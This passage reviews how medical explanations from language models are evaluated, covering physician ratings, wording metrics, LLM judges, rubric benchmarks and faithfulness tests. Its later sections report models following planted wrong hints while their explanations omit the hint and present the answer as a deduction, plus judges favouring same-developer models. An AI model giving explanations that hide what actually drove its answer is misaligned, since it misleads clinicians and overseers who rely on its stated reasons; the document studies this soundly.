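Jin and colleagues asked how often a correct answer comes with a bad explanation. They used 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that shows a picture, such as a scan or a photo of a rash, and offers five possible answers. They tested GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images, in October 2023 and March 2024. Their prompt asked it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, then reason step by step to an answer.

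Nine physicians, each from a different specialty, first answered the questions in their own field. They then read the official answer and explanation, marked each part of GPT-4V's response as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and explained any fault.

GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The physicians answered 77.8% correctly without looking anything up and 95.2% when they could. But 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers, about 60 of 169, had a flaw in at least one part of the explanation. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%.

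GPT-4V would have received full marks in two cases if graded only on its diagnoses, even though its explanations were flawed. In one, it correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis, a severe form of the disease, but did not recognize that two skin lesions photographed from different angles had the same cause. In the other, it correctly diagnosed an eye problem but gave no sound reason to exclude a very similar condition.

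The exact rate is uncertain. Some of the flaws may have been small, since "partially correct" covered minor omissions. The physicians also agreed least about the image descriptions, where they found the most flaws.

GPT-4V is long out of date, so its 35.5% shouldn't be applied to current models. More recent studies have measured different things, but they suggest that false statements have become less of a problem while omissions remain one. Afolabi and colleagues' physicians flagged an invented fact in only about one of 450 ratings. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote five deliberately difficult scenarios and 184 weighted criteria for a good response. Leading models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria, but only 32% to 42% of those the clinicians considered critical for safety. For over half of the critical criteria,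 no model succeeded.

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because nothing on the page looks wrong. A doctor who reads a sensible paragraph about a child's fever won't notice that it lacks a warning about meningitis unless she is already thinking of it. Clinicians can find such gaps more easily if they write the criteria before reading the responses, as those in Ismail and colleagues' study did.

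### What can sway a rater

Length may well have affected the ratings in the Kenyan study. The clinicians wrote by hand for 10 to 15 minutes and produced a median of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. A longer answer has room for more diagnoses and warnings, so it will tend to score better for completeness even if its author knows no more. The instructions also differed, because the clinicians were advising a nurse and could leave out what any nurse knows, while the models were prompted to act as a professor of primary healthcare.

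Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks were not equivalent, and that length and style may have revealed which answers came from a model. They also note that raters did not find much more irrelevant material in the long answers than in the short ones. That may mean the extra words were useful, or that raters are lenient about padding when the text is well organized. A direct test would give raters a long and a short version of the same explanation, with the same medical content.

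Fluent writing may also hide mistakes. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists independently score 1,200 answers to simulated patients' questions about their scans. Although instructed to put safety and accuracy ahead of fluency, each radiologist missed 12.4% of the deficiencies on average. In one case, the radiologists disagreed about an answer on a trauma report, then unanimously gave it the lowest score once they noticed a critical omission. Shin and colleagues blame the answer's professional tone for the initial oversight, which is plausible, but they did not test this by varying the tone.

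The same study shows how strongly a model's reasons for its scores can influence raters. Gemini 2.5 Flash had served as an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, and had explained its scores. After the three radiologists and a senior colleague read those explanations for 65 disputed answers, agreement (AC1) rose from 0.13 to 0.85, and the panel adopted the judge's scoring in about 90% of the conflicts.

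Shin and colleagues see this as the judge helping experts notice what they had overlooked, and in ten cases the panel lowered its scores after recognizing an invented or missing finding. But four people who discuss the same argument will probably agree more afterwards whether or not the argument is right. The panel overruled the judge in six cases, so it did not simply defer. Researchers could learn more by mixing some wrong reasons in with the judge's real ones and counting how many the panel accepted.

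Knowing the correct answer may also have influenced the raters, since both Jin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues gave it to them. This helps a rater who would otherwise have got the question wrong, but it may also make a weak argument look stronger because the rater already knows its conclusion is true. Neither study had people rate the same explanations without the answer, so the size of the effect is unknown. In Chen and colleagues' study, the models had the correct answer too, so the raters never saw a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer, which is the situation that matters most in a clinic.

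### One doctor per specialty

Judging an explanation well seems to require much the same knowledge as answering the question. Among Jin and colleagues' nine physicians, those who answered more questions correctly also found flaws in a larger share of GPT-4V's explanations, even though all nine had the official explanation in front of them. The rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 would mean identical orderings. But there were only nine physicians, and each saw different questions, so some of the pattern could come from the kinds of images in each specialty. If the pattern does reflect skill, the weaker raters probably missed some flaws, which would put the true rate of flawed explanations above 35.5%.

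Specialists who can do this work are scarce, so researchers often rely on just one. In Jin and colleagues' study, one physician rated all 13 cardiology questions and another rated all 13 neurology questions. With only one rater in a specialty, researchers can't calculate agreement or tell whether low scores reflect a harsh rater or a model that is bad at that specialty. The 34 cases with a second rater all came from general internal medicine, where doctors are easier to find.

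Other studies use doctors from outside the relevant field. The five physicians in Afolabi and colleagues' study came from specialties including general practice, dermatology, radiology and anesthetics. The paper's example post is from a 30-year-old woman with gynecological symptoms. A dermatologist can tell whether the reply is sensible and suitably urgent, but may not notice if it leaves out an unusual diagnosis.

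### What no reader can see

Even an ideal panel, with many specialists and precise criteria, would judge only the text of an explanation. A geneticist would rightly give the top score to a sound paragraph about the newborn's chromosome 22, whether the model had worked out the answer or memorized it.

Ratings labelled "faithfulness" therefore need a close look. Afolabi and colleagues' abstract refers to physicians' assessments of "explanation faithfulness", but the physicians scored logic, accuracy, completeness, urgency and harm. Those scores mostly measure correctness and how plausible a reply seems to an expert. One of the yes-or-no questions came closer to faithfulness, because it covered errors that a reply corrects without saying so. Physicians flagged this in at most 3.3% of the ratings for any model. An unacknowledged correction suggests that the written reasons are incomplete, but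 a model can also leave out what determined its answer without any visible sign.

Instruments for grading trainees can't fill this gap, because graders who use them accept the writer's account of their own thinking as accurate. Afolabi and colleagues also tested faithfulness more directly, by adding misleading hints to exam questions. ChatGPT-5, the model their physicians rated most accurate, usually followed the hints and never mentioned them in its explanations.

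## Can explanations be scored automatically?

Clinicians' ratings are too slow for a developer who wants to compare a dozen models on hundreds of questions. When Zhou and colleagues made such a comparison with MedThink-Bench, scoring took the medical experts about 62 hours on average. A language model took about five hours, and programs that compare wording took nine minutes. Automatic scores are much more trustworthy when an expert has already written down what to look for.

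### Comparing the wording

The simplest programs measure how closely an explanation resembles a reference explanation. ROUGE-L, a measure from 2004 that researchers first used on summaries, looks for the longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If the series has L words, the explanation m words and the reference n words, then:

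- precision P = L / m, the share of the explanation's words that match
- recall R = L / n, the share of the reference's words that match
- ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high

Suppose the reference is "the rash spares the nasolabial folds which favors lupus". The nasolabial folds are the creases from the nose to the corners of the mouth. The facial rash of lupus, an autoimmune disease, usually leaves them clear, while some other causes of a red face do not.

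| Explanation | L | P | R | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the rash involves the nasolabial folds which favors lupus" | 8 | 8/9 | 8/9 | 0.89 |
| "malar erythema that leaves the smile creases clear points to SLE" | 1 | 1/11 | 1/9 | 0.10 |

The first explanation gets the key finding backwards but matches eight of the nine words. The second is a correct paraphrase (malar erythema is redness over the cheeks, and SLE is short for the full medical name for lupus), but it shares only the word "the" with the reference.

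BERTScore is meant to compare meanings instead. It uses BERT, a language model from 2018 that turns each word into a list of numbers reflecting how the word is used in its sentence. BERTScore pairs each word of the explanation with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities to get a precision. It then pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word in the explanation to get a recall, and combines the two as ROUGE-L does. This helps with the paraphrase, because "SLE" and "lupus" are used in similar ways. It probably helps much less with the reversed finding, because "spares" and "involves" also appear in similar sentences.

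*LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) reports some odd scores from using BERT to compare whole texts. An empty explanation scored 0.31 for similarity to an expert's sentence about morphine, and garbled text about a chat session scored 0.88 against an expert's paragraph on pain relief for broken ribs.

On MedThink-Bench, all twelve models had average BERTScores between 0.55 and 0.63, while the average scores experts gave them ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. Med42-70B had the highest BERTScore, but the experts ranked it last. BLEURT, a version of BERT with further training for scoring text, did better and gave its highest score to the experts' favorite, MedGemma-27B.

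### Eleven measures against human raters

Chen and colleagues compared eleven automatic measures with the scores that their three raters had given to GPT-4's explanations of 30 Medbullets questions. The raters had scored completeness, correctness and relevance, so there were 33 correlations, and they ranged from −0.37 to 0.32. These are some of them:

| Measure | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness |
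|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval Coherence | 0.32 | 0.00 | −0.28 |
| G-Eval Consistency | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.34 |
| CTC Consistency | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.37 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| BERTScore | −0.06 | 0.14 | −0.04 |

With only 30 explanations, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.61, so the best measure could be useless or fairly good. Only the correlation of −0.37 differs from zero at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one or two such results in 33 tests. The study gives no good evidence that any of the measures works, but it is too small to show that none does. GPT-4's high average for correctness also left little variation for a program to detect.

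All 30 explanations came from one model, so the correlations can't show whether the measures distinguish good models from bad ones. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared how each measure ranked seven models. Most measures ranked GPT-4 above PaLM 2, as the raters had. CTC Consistency, which measures how well the question supports the explanation, ranked MedAlpaca first on both datasets, while nearly every other measure ranked it last. MedAlpaca had copied pieces of the question instead of explaining anything, and copied text is fully consistent with its source.

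Ranking models seems to be easier than scoring single texts. In *FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024), two senior medical students checked 345 plain-language summaries of clinical trials, written by three models. Automatic measures agreed with the students about which models were more accurate, but only weakly about individual summaries. For individual summaries, the rank correlations with the students' average ratings were between 0.15 and 0.29 for four established measures and about 0.47 for the best measure, GPT-4 acting as a judge. However, language models used as judges often gave faulty reasons for their scores.

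### A language model as the judge

An LLM judge can recognize "smile creases" and "nasolabial folds" as the same thing. G-Eval, an early method from 2023, is one way to turn such a judge's assessment into a number. As *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the judge receives a criterion such as coherence, writes steps for applying it, and then gives a score. The program averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. If the judge assigns a 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the result is 4.4. With GPT-4 as judge, G-Eval matched human ratings of summaries better than the older measures it was compared with. However, it scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones even when human raters preferred the human-written ones.

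Zhou and colleagues tested how much a judge gains from expert help. Without it, the judge worked as follows:

1. It received the question and the model's explanation.
2. It estimated how many reasoning steps the question required.
3. It counted how many of those steps the explanation supported well enough.
4. The score was the second number divided by the first.

With expert help, the judge used the steps that physicians had written for each MedThink-Bench question:

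1. It received the question, the explanation and one of the physicians' steps.
2. It answered yes or no to whether the explanation supported that step.
3. It repeated this for every step.
4. The score was the share of steps with a yes.

| Scorer | Correlation with experts' scores | Average scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | | 0.45 to 0.76 |
| LLM judge with the physicians' steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.48 to 0.77 |
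| LLM judge without them | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

Without the steps, the judge scored far too generously and could barely tell one explanation from another. With them, its scores came close to the experts', even though the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. When Zhou and colleagues tried other judges on one model's explanations, seven of them, including GPT-4o-mini, gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55. Three very small models gave averages between 0.70 and 0.89, so the steps don't help enough if the judge is too weak. Rewording the judge's instructions made little difference.

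The high correlations show that a judge can find listed steps in a paragraph, but not that it can assess medicine, because the experts also only checked whether each annotated step was present. An explanation also loses no points for adding a false statement. In the case of the man who caught pneumonia after his stroke, Llama-3.3-70B chose the wrong microbe and scored two out of three. It also called his normal white cell count slightly elevated, an error the score can't reflect.

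### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric can penalize bad content as well as reward required content. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 physician-written criteria, with positive points for content a good reply should have and negative points for harmful or mistaken content, as *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) summarizes. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to check whether a reply meets each criterion. The reply's score is its total points, including penalties, divided by the maximum possible points.

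An invented rubric for the woman who became breathless after her hip replacement might have these criteria:

- suspects a clot in the lung and advises an urgent scan (+10)
- mentions her recent operation (+6)
- explains why the clear chest X-ray matters (+4)
- recommends aspirin as the treatment for the clot (−8)

An explanation that meets the first two criteria but also recommends aspirin gets (10 + 6 − 8) / 20, or 0.40. One that only suspects the clot and advises the scan gets 0.50.

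OpenAI followed this in 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which concentrates on clinicians' own questions. *MDIA* (2026) reports that its 525 tasks came from 15,079 conversations, and that replies written by physicians scored 0.437. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the benchmark adjusts for length because longer replies have more chances to meet criteria. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that the medical model it describes scored 0.662, well above the physicians. But the developers had trained the model on the kinds of points that rubrics reward, so the score doesn't show that it gives better advice than doctors. In one round of this training, the average score rose from 0.503 to 0.601, but some cases got so much worse that the developers discarded the result. *MDIA* also notes that OpenAI both publishes the benchmark and sells models, which could create a conflict of interest.

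Rubrics are good at exposing omissions. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, wrote the five difficult scenarios on which models met most of the simple criteria but few of the critical ones. The full results for GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are more complicated:

| Weight of criterion | Number of criteria | Share met, lowest to highest model |
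|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80% to 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% to 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% to 38.1% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32.4% to 41.7% |

Ismail and colleagues describe this as an inversion of clinical priority. But the models did about as badly on medium-weight criteria as on critical ones, and the contrast depends on ten trivial items. All three models met every criterion for style and seven of the eight for following instructions, so it may be more accurate to say that they were good at format and poor at hard clinical content.

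The scenarios were also selected for difficulty, since each stayed in the set only if the models averaged below 60% on it. One scenario, about a woman with pre-eclampsia, severe asthma and twins, accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that no model met. Without it, the share of critical criteria that no model met falls from 51% to 31% (22 of 70).

That scenario also shows how much scores depend on the panel that writes the rubric. The central criterion required the models to call labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, a *relative* contraindication in asthma, meaning that a doctor should weigh its benefits against the risk of narrowing the airways. The models failed because they called it contraindicated outright, though some doctors would probably accept that stricter advice for a woman with severe asthma.

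In a less excusable failure, all three models missed that a patient's kidney injury came from combining an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a diuretic and a blood pressure drug. They also missed that the injury was slowing the body's removal of a toxic dose of salicylate, the family of drugs that includes aspirin.

### Points that are present but wrong

An explanation can also address every point on a list and get many of them wrong. A treatment plan that lists the drug, dose and duration looks complete even if the dose is wrong. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) scores long documents on eleven professional tasks, some of them medical. It extracts the content for each checklist item from both the model's text and an expert's reference, then compares the two. Jiang and colleagues report that models covered more than two-thirds of the checklist items on average, but the best model scored only 33.4 out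 of 100 for overall accuracy, and covering more items did little to predict accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend separate scores for completeness and correctness. They also want a missed safety-critical item to cap the total, because in an ordinary weighted sum several minor points can make up for a missing warning. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, similarly gives no credit to answers that meet too few of the 30 criteria for a case. But unless the criteria are weighted, a warning counts no more toward that minimum than a courtesy does.

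Penalties don't fully solve the problem of false statements, because a physician writing a rubric can't foresee every mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting single errors in otherwise unchanged answers to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark. They used thirteen kinds of error, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. Clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 answers and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or management. The rubrics often gave the original and the altered answer the same score. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference to the score.

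Most of the criteria that caught errors named a specific fact. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues tested very detailed rubrics on 490 pairs of correct and false answers and measured how often the correct answer scored higher, counting a tie as half. The figure for the hardest pairs was 0.79, where guessing would give 0.5. After they removed the fact-checking criteria, the figure fell to 0.66 and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Detailed rubrics also narrowed the gap between strong and weak judges, much as the physicians' steps had let GPT-4o-mini do well on MedThink-Bench.

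Looking up claims in outside sources caught some of the errors that the rubrics missed, but it also flagged the original answers. A model could also write the missing criteria. This would be cheaper, but *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a general benchmark on which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%.

### What agreement with humans is worth

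Researchers usually defend an LLM judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges on three general, non-medical benchmarks and collected about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, where the judge chooses the better of two responses, raw agreement with human experts was between 79% and 85%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.38 and 0.51. For every judge, kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement.

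Jiang and colleagues cite that gap as a general warning about raw agreement, which is sound, but the size of the gap differs on other tests. It averaged 24 points on JudgeBench, where the correct verdict is a matter of fact, and 10 points on RewardBench. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap even on MT-Bench. If a third of verdicts would match by chance, as Norman and colleagues assume, then 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.77. Part of the difference probably comes from ties, which they left out of the raw figure but apparently included in kappa.

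In Ismail and colleagues' study, three models acting as judges agreed with the clinicians on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. The study doesn't report kappa, but the clinicians marked 38% of the criteria as met. If the judges marked the same share, chance agreement would be about 53% and kappa would be between 0.85 and 0.89, which is still high. A bigger worry is that clinicians reconsidered a decision whenever at least two judges disagreed with them. Some clinicians may have changed their decisions to match the judges', which would raise the agreement without making the judges any better.

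For HealthBench, OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 between GPT-4.1 and physicians. This figure averages the scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't do well by always choosing the more common answer. Random guessing gives about 0.5. GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians is modest, but physicians agree with one another only about as well. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, two physicians reached 0.756 on the same kind of measure, with a kappa of 0.51.

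A judge can agree with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other and still be systematically harsh or lenient. Every judge that *JHealthBench-L* considered was stricter than the physicians' settled verdicts. *MeditronFO* (2026) found the opposite, more lenient scoring, when it replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge of one OpenAI model. With Gemma-4-31B as the judge, the model's score rose by about 7 points on the full benchmark and 12 on its hard subset. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the scores were 16 and 27 points above OpenAI's figures. Differences of that size could easily reverse a ranking of models, so scores from different judges aren't comparable.

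A model can be consistent as a judge and still be biased. In Norman and colleagues' audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly identical verdicts when it repeated a comparison, but its choices also tended to depend on which response came first. Researchers can detect this bias by swapping the order. The audit found almost no preference for longer responses, a common complaint about judges in 2023. That result comes from a single set of instructions for comparing pairs, so it doesn't rule out a preference for length when a judge uses a rubric.

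The choice of judge matters most when the task is hard. On JudgeBench, kappa was 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.33 for GPT-4o-mini, but on MT-Bench the two differed by only about 0.09. The strongest judges in the audit date from early 2026, and their successors may well do better.

### Combining everything into one score

The methods so far measure correctness and completeness. LExT, the score that Shailya and colleagues propose, adds faithfulness. Its plausibility half is the average of two parts:

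- **Correctness** is the similarity between the explanation and an expert's, according to BERT, reduced when few of the explanation's medical terms appear in the expert's. A check of whether the explanation suits the question serves as a fallback.
- **Consistency** is 1 minus the variance of the similarity when the model answers again or the question is reworded.

Its faithfulness half has three tests. One asks whether the explanation can answer questions drawn from it. Another rewrites the explanation to argue for the opposite answer and checks whether the model changes its mind. The last removes keywords that the model named as important and checks whether it admits to lacking information. With P for plausibility and F for faithfulness, the final score is:

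LExT = (P + F) / 2 − (P − F)² / (2(P + F)) = 2PF / (P + F)

This is the harmonic mean, which ROUGE-L also uses to combine precision and recall. It pulls the score toward the lower of the two numbers, and Shailya and colleagues want a model to do well on both.

The formula can give the same score to models with opposite problems. On QPain, a set of cases about pain relief, BioMistral had a plausibility of 0.77 and a faithfulness of 0.24, for a LExT of 0.36. A model with those two scores reversed would also get 0.36. A doctor should be wary of BioMistral because its explanations are persuasive but don't reliably show how it reached its answers. The other model's explanations would be medically poor, but they would help an auditor find out what it had relied on.

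Consistency, which is half of the plausibility score, can't fall below 0.75, because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. All six models scored at least 0.96. These high scores raise plausibility even when the content is bad. For example, Meditron's correctness on QPain was only 0.33, but its plausibility was 0.66. The name "plausibility" is also misleading, because no reader judges whether the explanation is convincing.

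A model gets full marks on the second faithfulness test if it abandons a correct answer after receiving a false argument. This measures how easily the model can be persuaded to change its answer, which a hospital might consider a fault. Meditron did well on the keyword test on QPain partly because it often replied "Unknown" by default. The first test may not count towards the faithfulness score, since nearly all the published scores equal the average of the other two tests. Anyone choosing a model would learn more from the separate results than from the combined score.

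### Mistakes that judges share with models

LLM judges are now good at checking an explanation against something specific, such as a list of steps or a patient's record. Genovese and colleagues describe a system called VeriFact that compares statements in a hospital summary with the patient's notes. It agreed with clinicians' settled verdicts on up to 92.7% of sentences. Judges can also recognize many plain falsehoods without help. In another study they describe, by Diekmann and colleagues, five open models judged 1,080 answers to patients' questions, and three experts' ratings served as the standard:

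| What the judge assessed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 98% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate content | 95% |
| Extent of possible harm | 70% |
| Missing content | 68% |

The highest figures overstate how well the judges did, because most of the answers were fine and a judge could score well by approving everything. But the judges also flagged nearly all of the 35 answers that the researchers had deliberately made false but plausible. They were weaker at noticing what an answer had left out, and a rubric helps most with that.

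The risk is greatest when the judge has to supply the medical knowledge itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers then used some models to mark the others. A judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer. It also marked stronger models' correct answers as wrong when it had made a mistake on the same question.

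An automated judge could miss a widespread medical misconception. For example, GPT-4 described diphenhydramine as safe for older patients when it answered the pharmacy question about nausea. A judge that had learned the same misconception from similar text would approve the sentence, and a second judge might well agree. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns of this risk when one GPT model grades clinical text from another.

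Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because judges tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation. For these ten judges, it gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. A researcher who ignored the shared errors would have declared a significant winner without enough evidence in up to 28% of comparisons between systems.

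Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized scoring models from two vendors and found that both kinds disagreed with human raters in the same places. Some of those disagreements may be rater errors, or may reflect unwritten conventions that the raters knew and the judges didn't, and only a person who knows the subject can tell which.

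Hossain and colleagues recommend having people label a small set of trusted examples, then using it to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. For medical explanations, the set should include persuasive but false ones, and the labelers need to know the specialty well enough to spot the errors.

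## Does the explanation report what produced the answer?

Even an expert can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Researchers have to change something in the question or inside the model and check whether the effect on the answer is what the explanation implies.

A close correlation between scores for answers and scores for reasons can't replace this kind of experiment. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), ten models diagnosed hospital patients and justified their diagnoses, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 across 3,033 responses. This doesn't rule out "superficial pattern-matching", although the paper concludes that it does. A justification scored well only if it resembled an expert panel's, and a model with the wrong diagnosis could hardly produce the panel's argument for the right one. A model that recognized the disease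 from a superficial pattern and then wrote out the textbook argument for it would have scored well on both diagnosis and justification.

Many medical researchers nevertheless assume that written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 35 medical AI papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought, and judged that 14 relied on this assumption for their central claims.

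An explanation can be unfaithful by leaving out something that influenced the answer or by citing something that didn't. Hint tests look for the first problem, and ablation tests look for the second. Both go back to general studies from 2023, which Barez and colleagues summarize. Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued for the wrong option in detail. Lanham and colleagues edited the chain of thought, for example by deleting a step, and found that the model sometimes gave the same answer anyway.

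### Adding a hint

Afolabi and colleagues ran hint tests on the three models whose advice their physicians rated. The procedure had four steps:

1. Each model answered 100 MedQA questions and explained each answer in two to four sentences.
2. The researchers asked the same questions again with a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", naming a wrong option.
3. They counted how often the model gave the hinted answer.
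4. A program searched the explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint".

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed wrong hints about as often when it mentioned them (41 of 51) as when it didn't (39 of 49).

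When the hint named the right option, all three models scored 99% or 100%, and none of them, not even Claude, mentioned the hint. This omission is less serious because the models would have answered most of those questions correctly anyway, and the hint changed only 9 to 14 answers in 100. In those cases, though, the explanation presented an answer taken from the hint as a deduction from the patient's findings.

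Doctors' prompts often contain suggestions, even though nobody plants a false answer key in a real consultation. A referral letter may name the suspected disease, or a doctor may type "I think this is pneumonia" before asking for an opinion. If the model's reply supports pneumonia, the doctor may take it for an independent second opinion. Afolabi and colleagues' results suggest that the reply could be repeating her own opinion, with an explanation that doesn't mention her suggestion as the source.

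It is debatable whether the models were wrong to follow the hints. The prompt stated the answer as a fact, and developers train models to take the user's information seriously. Either way, faithfulness depends on whether the explanation mentions the hint's influence.

In the same study, answer position had almost no effect, though it had misled the older models in 2023. Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three solved examples in which the right option was always B, then a question whose right answer was another option. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned position, which was accurate because position had hardly influenced the answers. Newer models may resist this trick better, or MedQA may be too easy for it to work, as Afolabi and colleagues suggest. Three examples may also have been too few to set up a pattern.

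Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, tested more kinds of hint on more questions. They took 1,804 multiple-choice questions and wrote 14 hinted versions of each, pairing each of seven kinds of hint with two target options. Some versions cited a clinical guideline, some gave the user's own opinion, and others highlighted an option or referred to an earlier answer from the model. Seven models produced about 189,000 responses, and another model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether each explanation acknowledged the hint.

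GPT-4o acknowledged hints only 20% to 30% of the time, although it was among the best at resisting them. QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, acknowledged them 84% of the time. Acknowledgment also depended heavily on the type of hint, averaging below 10% when the hint came from structured background information or the model's own earlier answer. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the differences between them are more informative than any single figure.

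There is a problem with the published definition of faithfulness. Let b be the model's answer without a hint, h the hinted option and a the answer with the hint. Ji and colleagues define two rates, both as averages over all hinted prompts:

- **Sycophancy** is how often a = h and b ≠ h, meaning that the model switched to the hinted option.
- **Chain-of-thought faithfulness** is how often a = h, b ≠ h and the explanation mentions the hint.

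By these definitions, a model's faithfulness score can't exceed its sycophancy score, and a model that never follows a hint scores zero for faithfulness. QwQ-32B could reach 84% only by following at least 84% of hints, which seems inconsistent with the report that it followed them less often than average. Ji and colleagues probably divided by the number of switched answers instead. That would be more sensible, because an explanation doesn't need to mention a hint that didn't change the answer.

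### Why an explanation might omit a hint

Some acknowledgments may escape detection. Afolabi and colleagues' program recognized only phrases containing the word "hint" or "hinted", so it would miss "as you indicated, the answer is B". They checked a sample by hand and found no mistakes, but they describe their rates as lower bounds. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) shows how much the choice of detector can matter. It applies three detectors to the same 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced:

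| Detector | Explanations counted as faithful |
|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 74.4% |
| Search for set phrases, then LLM judges | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet as judge, with a stricter standard | 69.7% |

The stricter standard required the hint to play a real part in the stated reasoning. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the last two detectors differed by 30.6 percentage points. A gap that large could easily reverse a comparison between two studies, but ChatGPT-5's rate of zero would become high under a different detector only if its explanations very often referred to the hint without using the word "hint".

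The models also had only two to four sentences for each explanation, which may be just enough for the medical argument. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that allowing models to reason at greater length raised the share of hints they mentioned to as much as 90% in some settings. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reason before they write a reply, and their developers don't release that reasoning in full. The models may have mentioned the hint there, but a doctor wouldn't see it.

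Zaman and Srivastava object on more basic grounds that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model carries out many computations at once, and a short text can report only some of them. They also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer by influencing the written reasoning. In the newborn's case, a hint that the answer is D might lead a model to write about lithium and the tricuspid valve, and that argument might then lead it to choose D. The explanation would accurately report the argument but leave out the hint.

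This is a good reason not to demand that an explanation list everything. It is a weaker defense of the explanations in Afolabi and colleagues' test, because the wrong hints changed 72% to 82% of the answers. An explanation that omits the main cause misleads its reader even if every sentence describes something the model did. In the lithium example, a doctor would want to know that the argument began with the hint.

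Hint tests are useful because the researchers add the hint themselves, so they know what caused the answer to change. When a hint reverses an answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out a cause of the answer. But as Barez and colleagues point out, a model that always mentions hints could still be unfaithful about everything else.

### Removing what the explanation cites

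Ablation tests start from the reasons the model gives. Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time with a visible redaction mark and asked the question again. Their main measure is:

Causal density = (1/N) × Σ (kᵢ / Tᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions, Tᵢ is the number of steps the model gave for question i, and kᵢ is the number of removals that changed its answer. If a model gave four steps and one removal changed the answer, that question contributes 0.25. The causal density was 0.10 for ChatGPT-5, 0.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.12 for Claude 4.1 Opus, so removing a clue changed the answer only about one time in ten.

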